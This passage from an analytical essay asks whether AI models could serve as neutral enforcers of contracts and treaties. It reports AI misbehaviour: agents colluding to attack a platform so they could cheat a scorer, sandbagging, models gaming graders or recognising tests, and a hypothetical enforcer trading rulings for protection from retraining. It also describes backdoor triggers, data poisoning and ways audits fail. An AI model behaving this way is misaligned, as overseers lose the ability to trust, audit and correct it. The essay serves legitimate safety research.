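More training had made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. An AI judge with this tendency might rule neutrally only because it expected neutral rulings to score well. Like the FINRA arbitrators, who have to please whoever controls their next job, it would have to please its grader, so the grader would be worth capturing too. If an operator trained new versions on users' ratings, and companies rated every ruling while most customers rated none, the judge could gradually learn to please companies.

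The experiment doesn't show that the AI models people use today would do this. Trying to get a good score is very different from trying to gain power. The versions of o3 it tested had also received no safety training, and nobody asked them to judge anything.

AI systems meant to check each other might also cooperate instead. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR with Redwood Research, concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

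The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. They joined partly because they expected the results to be useful to everyone and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

A panel of AI judges is a safeguard only if its members decide separately. Finnveden and colleagues' vote among copies depends on this, as do the three computers in Cankaya's treaty design. Hurwicz's circle of guards fails when all three join the theft, and in July hundreds of agents joined in without anyone bribing them. Parties should therefore test whether the judges can communicate, even if the operator says they are isolated.

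The incident is weaker evidence about what AI judges would try to do if they could communicate. The agents had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the same scorer, while judges applying a contract may have no such shared interest. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model. The investigators spent just six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

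If an enforcer did have lasting aims, bribery would become possible again. *AI Integrity* lists retraining and decommissioning among the risks a misaligned AI faces if people catch it. A party could offer to protect the enforcer from both in return for a favourable ruling. This is speculative, but it means that an enforcer that doesn't care about its future is in one respect safer than one that does.

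### One model, every case

Someone who captures a human judge wins only the cases that judge hears. Copies of one AI model could hear every case, so tampering with the model before it is copied would affect every case. Suppose an insurer is a party to 10,000 disputes worth $1,000 each. The table compares 1,000 human judges, who hear ten cases each, with one model that hears all 10,000. It assumes a 10% chance of catching a corrupt judge or engineer.

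| | One of 1,000 human judges | One AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases affected by capture | 10 | 10,000 |
| Most that capture is worth to the insurer | $10,000 | $10 million |
| What the person bribed must stand to lose, to refuse the full amount | $90,000 | $90 million |
| Share of a $100,000 audit budget | $100 | $100,000 |

These are upper limits, because the insurer would have won some of the cases anyway. Even so, losing their careers would cost most judges more than $90,000, while very few engineers have $90 million to lose. The insurer could try to bribe all 1,000 judges, but it would almost certainly fail to keep this secret. If each person had only a 1% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody would report it would be 99% with a single engineer, but about 0.004% with 1,000 judges.

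The last row of the table gives the main argument on the other side. Auditors can spend a thousand times as much on the one model as on each judge, and they can give it the same case repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts. If this raised the chance of catching a corrupt engineer from 0.1 to 0.9, having about $1.1 million to lose would be enough to make the engineer refuse the bribe, and a senior engineer's career could plausibly be worth that much.

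A steady bias is also easier to detect over many cases. If a neutral judge would find for the insurer in 50% of cases, a captured model that did so in 53% would stand out over 10,000 cases, because chance alone would usually shift the rate by only about half a percentage point. Nobody could detect the same bias in a human judge who had heard ten cases. But auditors need to know what a neutral judge would do, and the dispute over the National Arbitration Forum's 94% win rate showed how hard that can be.

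More auditing doesn't help if the auditors use tools that share the judge's flaws. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker who can tamper with a developer's training process could also compromise the AI system that monitors the model. Using models from several developers would make this harder, but Hammond and colleagues point out that developers train on much of the same data, which could give their models the same weaknesses.

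Scale matters less when a treaty between two rivals may depend on a single ruling. Capturing one human judge with the deciding vote could be worth as much as capturing an AI model. Auditors could still test the model on thousands of practice cases, but they would have no record of real rulings to check for bias.

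## Could rival parties verify that the enforcer is neutral?

Auditors can copy an AI judge, give it the same case a thousand times and look at its internal workings, none of which they can do with a human judge. But rival parties would distrust each other's auditors, so each would need methods it could use itself.

### Testing how it behaves

The simplest check is to simulate high-stakes situations and observe how the model behaves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing these situations more heavily than ordinary ones, for example by giving the model a pivotal role in a simulated crisis. They argue that testers at least as capable as the model have an advantage because they would notice any flaw in the simulation that could reveal it as a test.

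Human testers may not have that advantage. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers then weakened the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

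Finnveden and colleagues also point out that a model might recognise inputs that testers can't produce. For example, a developer could secretly choose two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and train the model to favour one side whenever a case file contains them. Multiplying such primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard, so even testers who knew the product couldn't work out which numbers to try.

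Very long disputes are another example, because they take a lot of resources to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues would put the model under supervision whenever it receives an input that the testers couldn't have generated. The parties to a contract could also keep many strange inputs from reaching the enforcer by having a separate program reword all the evidence first. Rewording would destroy a trigger made of exact digits or phrases, but not one that depends on meaning, such as any dispute about a naval blockade.

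The parties could also run a swap test on the real case. Suppose a hidden trigger makes the model rule for firm A, whose case is weak. Before the ruling takes effect, another copy of the model decides the same file with the two firms' names exchanged. Firm A now has the strong case, so it wins again. A neutral model would have ruled for a different firm each time, so the parties know that something is wrong and can send the case to a human. To pass the test, the model would have to detect the swapped file and rule against A.

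For a single decisive ruling, this is a better safeguard than any number of practice cases. But it works poorly for famous countries, because a model that can identify them from the facts could favour the same one whichever name it is given.

### Looking inside the model

Rival parties can't expect a full list of an AI enforcer's aims any time soon, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, used to focus on explaining them completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, as Nanda and colleagues describe.

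Partial inspection is more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading its input and writing its answer. The autoencoder converts them into a description and then tries to rebuild them from it, so a good description has to contain enough information to do that. A tool like this might reveal that an AI judge's activations refer to its developer while it is reading an unrelated contract. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

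Such tools matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

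Inspecting the model's internals also requires its weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model or practise manipulating it. So the inspection would have to take place in a sealed facility. Each side would have to bring its own tools, because a developer that had built a hidden loyalty into the model could also supply a tool that failed to detect it.

### Searching for a planted aim

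Researchers test these methods by having one team hide something in a model and another team look for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite an early game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. For their own test, they built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

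| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%. Tools that used the models' activations helped with the easiest group but made the agent slightly worse at auditing the harder ones, partly because false leads distracted it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's best models would probably do better. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

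False accusations were a serious problem in an auditing game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three models that weren't sandbagging, partly because the other team had given the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

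False accusations between rivals could wreck an agreement as surely as a captured judge could. A state that wanted to discredit the audits could plant harmless oddities for auditors to find.

More encouragingly, training the game's sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the relevant test always restored their full performance, so sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Rivals could try something similar by jointly retraining the enforcer on rulings they both accept. But training on examples from other tasks didn't work, so joint retraining might not remove favouritism in situations that nobody had thought to include.

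Auditors of a treaty between two states would also have an advantage, because they would already know which parties a secret loyalty might favour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, questioning the models began to work once the auditors knew whom the loyalty favoured, and some techniques succeeded in up to 17% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 30 attempts would find the loyalty about 96% of the time. However, no technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts when the researchers mixed the examples that taught the loyalty into a much larger set of ordinary training conversations.

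### Checking how it was made

If rivals can't reliably find a loyalty in a finished model, they could try to prove that nobody put one there. The developer would give them hashes of the training data, the training program and the model's starting weights, and save a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors could then repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and check that their result matches the later copy.

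As with the re-checks in Gujarat, spot checks would probably miss a single act of tampering, and checking every stage by repeating it would take as much computation as training the model again.

Joint training would be expensive, but it would give both sides the same assurance. Each state would run the whole process on its own chips and compare hashes with the other after every stage, so tampering by either would cause a mismatch. The two sets of chips would have to round every number exactly the same way, because tiny differences grow as training continues.

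All this would prove that the model came from the agreed data, but not that the data were clean. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set contained a billion documents, a random sample of a million would have a 22% chance of including any of the 250.

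An AI monitor could read everything instead. In the loyalty experiment, a monitor rated how suspicious each conversation looked in samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, only one of the three with the highest rating was. With a billion documents, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms. The paper cites research suggesting that an attacker could write training data that pass on a loyalty without looking suspicious.

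Joint training wouldn't reveal an aim that arose by accident, either. Both states would reproduce the same accident, and their hashes would match.

### Panels of rival models

Since none of these checks is reliable, the parties might do better with a design that tolerates a bad model. The obvious one is a panel of three models from rival developers that decides by majority. Suppose each model gets 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same case is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

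| How the models' failures are related | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% |
| A shared cause governs half of the cases | 6.4% |
| They always coincide | 10% |

The middle row is the average of the other two and corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' errors. Real models seem to be close to that. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers to each of 400 questions, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The models were right about 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. On a harder set of questions about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average member.

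Choosing models from rival developers didn't help much. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. A larger panel that included weaker open models made more independent errors. It was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on the first set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) but slightly more accurate on the safety questions (71% against 68%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

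Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of American, Chinese and French models on whether one sentence follows from another. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its best member alone managed 71.8%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no clear advantage for juries of models over the best single judge in any of seven comparisons.

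These experiments measure honest mistakes. A panel should be more useful against capture, because a loyalty that one developer plants in its own model won't normally appear in its rivals' models. If a state that deserves to lose has captured the only judge, it wins every time. If it has captured one of three judges, it wins only when at least one of the other two makes a mistake in its favour. With a 10% error rate, that happens in 19% of cases if their errors are independent and in 10% if they always coincide.

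The panel's protection is weaker in close cases, where the honest judges are more likely to err, and it disappears if an attacker can compromise several models at once. Developers all train on text from the internet, so poisoned documents online could end up in the training data of every model on the panel.

A panel for two rival states might include one model from each and a third from elsewhere. If each state's model always ruled in that state's favor, the third would decide every case, much like the neutral judge at the Claims Tribunal in The Hague. The panel would then be exactly as accurate as the third model, and there would be as much reason to capture that model as if it decided cases alone.

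### Lotteries, fresh copies and human appeals

Drawing the judge at random from a pool of ten models would also make capture less useful, since an attacker who had captured one model would get it as the judge in only a tenth of cases. If the draw happens after both sides submit their arguments, neither can tailor them to a particular model.

The parties can run this lottery without trusting anyone. Each chooses a long random number and publishes its hash. Then both reveal their numbers and add them, and the last digit of the sum selects the model. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. A party that refuses to reveal its number should lose the case, because otherwise it could back out whenever it disliked the result. But the lottery doesn't protect against a bias that all ten models share.

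Using a fresh copy for each case removes anything the model might have picked up from earlier ones, including promises made by a party. Finnveden and colleagues note that frequent resets also make testing easier, because tests only need to cover the period before the next reset. The parties could give several copies the same evidence in different orders and investigate if the verdict changes. But anything training left in the weights will be in every copy.

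People can hear appeals, but the parties have to decide which rulings should be open to appeal. *JuryProbe* (2026) warns that agreement among AI judges can be misleading when they share errors, and proposes sending risky decisions to a checker that consults outside evidence. In Kohli's experiment, about 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. The losing side should therefore be able to appeal unanimous verdicts as well as split ones, and human reviewers should check a random sample of the cases that nobody appeals.

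An appeal is useful only if people can review the ruling before the damage is done. Money can stay in escrow for a month during the review, but an enforcer that has to respond to a missile launch may have only minutes.

### How much verification is enough?

The argument that rivals need only enough assurance to make a deal better than having none is right in principle. Let *G* be what a state gains, compared with no deal, if the enforcer is neutral, and *L* what it loses if the enforcer is captured by its rival. The state should sign if it thinks the chance of capture is below

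*G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a party stands to gain 10 or lose 10, it can accept any risk below 50%. If it could lose 90 instead of 10, the risk has to be below 10%.

Imperfect audits can close some of that gap. Suppose a state starts with a 20% suspicion that the enforcer is captured, and an audit finds nothing suspicious. If the audit detects half of all captured models and wrongly flags a tenth of neutral ones, the state's suspicion should fall to about 12%. A second, independent audit with the same result would lower it to about 7%, low enough for the state to sign even when it could lose 90. But if the second audit misses the same loyalties as the first, the suspicion stays near 12% and the state should refuse. Two audits that use similar AI tools may well have this weakness, for the same reason that panels do.

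The success rates used in these calculations are probably also too optimistic. A government trying to capture an enforcer would have far more time and money than the research teams had, and it could test a hidden loyalty against every published auditing method before using it in the enforcer.

The argument is also better evidence of what rivals would sign than of the enforcer's neutrality. A state that expects to be attacked next year has so much to gain from a deal that it might reasonably accept a 40% chance that its rival would capture the enforcer.

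The size of *L* depends largely on how the parties design the deal. If they can appeal rulings, replace the model and keep their own weapons, a captured enforcer can do only limited damage, and today's methods may be good enough. If they give it enough force to defeat them both, they could lose almost everything, and no published audit comes close to providing the certainty they would need.

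## What could go wrong if the enforcer works as agreed?

An enforcer that nobody has captured can still do harm. Neutrality only means treating the parties alike, so it doesn't protect people who are affected by the agreement but never signed it.

### Deals at other people's expense

Price-fixing is a commitment problem too. Suppose two cement makers each earn 10 million a year when they compete. If both charged a high price, each would earn 20 million, but a firm that secretly undercut the other would earn 30 million. Neither can trust the other, and courts won't enforce a cartel agreement. Many cartels collapse for this reason, which is good for customers. An AI enforcer that held a deposit of 15 million from each firm would make undercutting unprofitable. It could treat the two firms equally while their customers paid higher prices.

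Coup plotters also struggle to trust each other, since each will join only if enough others do, and any of them could gain by informing. Forethought, which favours developing AI arbitrators and auditors, warns that such tools could also help with price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, especially if they are confidential. It still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against these abuses. But people can't organise against a deal they don't know about, and an AI inspector that keeps no record of what it reads would protect a cartel's price list as well as it protects a trade secret.

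### The slowdown lawsuit

It can be hard to tell a harmful agreement from a useful one. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade.

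Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had replied that the work needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that this exchange shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

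The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. In July, senior employees at several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging this competitive pressure.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why an enforcer might make the companies' legal position worse. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its justification. A joint pause in AI development looks much like an agreement to limit output. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove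 that an illegal agreement existed.

Felstead considers a version in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests new models and triggers pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend in court, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. An AI enforcer in the auditor's role would face the same objection.

A safety motive might not be a sufficient defence, either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring companies to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He doesn't expect one soon. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI companies, though many wanted clearer guidance.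 One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but so is the case for a pause. The same terms could spare the public a catastrophe or protect four companies from competition, depending on how dangerous the next models are. An enforcer that checked only whether each company had kept to the terms would never consider that danger.

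### Could an AI enforcer refuse unlawful deals?

Courts do consider the public when they decide whether to enforce a contract. Under a rule quoted in the textbook chapter *Legality*, American judges won't enforce a term if legislation forbids it or if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In an example from *Restatement Second Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, a business owner pays a would-be competitor $50,000 to stay out of the local market. The promise is unenforceable, so the competitor can open a shop anyway.

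Other cases require more judgement. LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists what a court should weigh, including what the parties expected, how serious the misconduct was and how closely it was connected to the disputed term.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on bank shares using inside information, but the bet never took place and Patel wanted his money back. The court considered the purpose of the law against such bets, whether other public policies mattered, and whether refusing Patel's claim would be proportionate. It ordered Mirza to repay the money. Mondaq's *Patel v Mirza (2016)* describes how three judges objected to this method because they thought such open-ended factors would make the law uncertain.

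Returning the deposits would also be a sensible rule for an AI enforcer. A court can refuse to help either side and leave the money where it is, but an enforcer that holds both cement makers' deposits has to decide what to do with them. If it gave each deposit back to its owner, neither firm would profit from the illegal deal, and nothing would hold the cartel together.

Deciding which deals to refuse is harder. If the enforcer weighed public policy for itself, it would be choosing how much competition to give up for safety. One of the Chamber's experts argued that even the antitrust agencies lack the remit and expertise for this kind of balancing. The enforcer would also have much more discretion, which would make it more worth capturing.

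For ordinary contracts, the enforcer could leave most of these decisions to legislators and judges. It would refuse a short list of clearly illegal deals, such as price-fixing, and stop enforcing any other contract if a named court ordered it to. The parties would have to register each contract, because a court can't block a deal it doesn't know about. The main drawback is that the government behind the court might cancel deals for political reasons, a risk that two rival states would be unlikely to accept.

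Treaties are harder still, because no court has authority over all the states that sign them. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe between them. A neutral enforcer would have held both to that division. Under modern international law, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a few basic rules, such as the ban on aggression, and an AI could be built to apply those rules. But states planning to divide a neighbour would choose an enforcer without them. The neighbour's protection would then depend on whether the suppliers of the chips and models refused to take part.

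### Threats that nobody can take back

An enforcer that can make promises binding would help extortionists as well as honest sellers. Suppose hackers lock files worth $1 million to a hospital, and the hospital thinks there is a 40% chance that the hackers would restore them after being paid. It would pay at most $400,000. If a trusted enforcer held the ransom until the files were restored, the hospital would pay up to $1 million.

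Hammond and colleagues warn that when several sides can make binding commitments, these may be incompatible. An example from Fearon shows how this could happen. Two players are dividing $100, and fighting is worth $30 to each. Suppose they would normally split the money equally.

Now suppose an enforcer will hold anyone to a public vow. Player A deposits $35 and will lose it if A ever accepts less than $65. Even accepting $64 would leave A with $29, so A would rather fight. Player B would then give in and take $35, which is still better than fighting. But B could make the same vow. The table shows what each player gets, with A's amount first.

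| | B makes no vow | B vows to take at least $65 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no vow** | $50, $50 | $35, $65 |
| **A vows to take at least $65** | $65, $35 | $30, $30 |

If both make the vow, they demand a total of $130 out of $100 and have to fight. Suppose they choose at the same time, and each expects the other to make the vow with probability *p*. Making the vow is then worth 65 − 35*p* on average, and not making it is worth 50 − 15*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.75, so if both players reason alike, each will make the vow three-quarters of the time. They will fight in about 56% of cases, and each will get $38.75 on average, instead of the $50 they would have had without the enforcer.

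If the players can see each other's vows, whoever makes one first has the advantage, so both have a reason to rush. Hammond and colleagues call this a "commitment race". A government in such a race might bind itself before it knew what its rival wanted or how much harm a war would do.

The enforcer could prevent many of these threats by accepting only promises made to somebody who wants them, and letting that person cancel them. A buyer has no reason to cancel the seller's promise to ship a bicycle. But player B would gladly cancel A's vow and offer $50, which A would take rather than fight for $30. Since everyone can foresee this, the vow would be useless as a threat.

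Player A could try to get around the rule by signing a contract with an ally under which A must pay the ally $35 if A settles with B for less than $65. The ally would want this promise, and B could not cancel it because B is not a party to the contract. The enforcer would therefore also have to refuse contracts that punish someone for settling with somebody else. Two states could still agree that an attack by either would bring retaliation, because both would want that promise.

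A threat that keeps the peace can still do serious harm if a machine carries it out by mistake. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled the country's leaders. They also describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system.

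Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, but a threat may be convincing only if nobody can stop it from being carried out. If the penalty is a missile strike, a false alarm could kill millions of people, so it is probably better to keep people involved and accept a less convincing threat.

### Who can switch it off?

Parties that can switch off an enforcer whenever they like may do so as soon as it rules against them, but if they can't switch it off at all, it governs them, which is Weingast's dilemma again. Several designs fall between these extremes.

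| Design | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry date | A bad enforcer can't last forever | A party that is growing stronger can wait |
| Removal by joint consent | Neither party can escape alone | A party that benefits from a fault can refuse |
| Limited powers, backed by collateral | A bad enforcer can do only limited damage | A party can abandon the collateral and break the deal |

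An expiry date works well for a temporary danger, such as a period when two states are unsure which will develop a new weapon first, but badly when the temptation to cheat comes late. In the earlier two-year example, the rising side had no reason to cheat until the second year, so an enforcer that expired after the first would have been useless, and the declining side would have attacked at once. The parties could reduce this problem by renewing a ten-year agreement every five years. If one refused, the other would have five years' warning, with the enforcer still in place.

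How well removal by joint consent works depends heavily on what happens when the parties disagree. A single government was able to shut down the WTO's Appellate Body by vetoing appointments. If every government had to agree to end an institution, one could keep it alive against the wishes of all the others. Letting an outsider decide would avoid both problems, but the outsider would then be worth capturing. Joint consent also gives people outside the agreement no vote on whether it continues.

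With collateral, a party that breaks the agreement loses its deposit. In the two-year example, the rising side would gain 0.4 by breaking its promise, so a deposit of 0.5 would be enough to deter it, and a corrupt enforcer could take no more than that deposit. This is probably the best design when the parties can put up more than they would gain by cheating. But no deposit would be large enough to deter a state that could win control of the world by breaking its word. Only an enforcer with overwhelming force could bind such a state, and the parties might never be able to remove that enforcer.

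### Agreements that outlast everyone

Rulers have often wanted their arrangements to last forever, but rulers die, their successors disagree, and foreign armies invade. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of these sources of change. AI systems don't age, and an institution could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and keep spare copies around the world. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

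Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" for a change after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. But they point out that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state adds up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years is about 63%.

The people who negotiate a lasting deal might also design it to benefit themselves and harm everyone else. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they would act together against revolutions in other states, and the next year Austrian troops restored the king of Naples to absolute power. Such alliances used to depend on soldiers willing to fight and officials willing to obey. In the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, AI could do all the necessary work, including watching for rebels. A few leaders could then guarantee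 one another's power without anyone else's cooperation.

Companies could do something similar on a smaller scale. ProMarket mocked one alliance of technology companies as the "AI Avengers", a private group that would, without government oversight, protect civilisation from a danger its members had created. Requiring legislatures to approve long-term deals in public would help, at least in countries where the legislature is independent.

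Some agreements should probably still be very hard to undo. A single lapse in a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation could be fatal. If such a ban came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95% chance of passing each time, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten renewals. Finnveden and colleagues also mention that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and they argue that some stability may be necessary to stop a future group from locking in something worse.

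A narrow ban is also much less dangerous to make permanent than a settlement that divides up all the world's wealth and territory. If the ban turns out to be a mistake, people lose the use of one technology, while a mistaken division could leave most of them poor or powerless for good. But someone would still have to decide whether a lasting ban covered weapons its drafters never imagined.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would let later generations correct a mistake without letting one government abolish the rules. But the enforcer would have to recognise a genuine vote, and anyone who could rig the count could rewrite the agreement.
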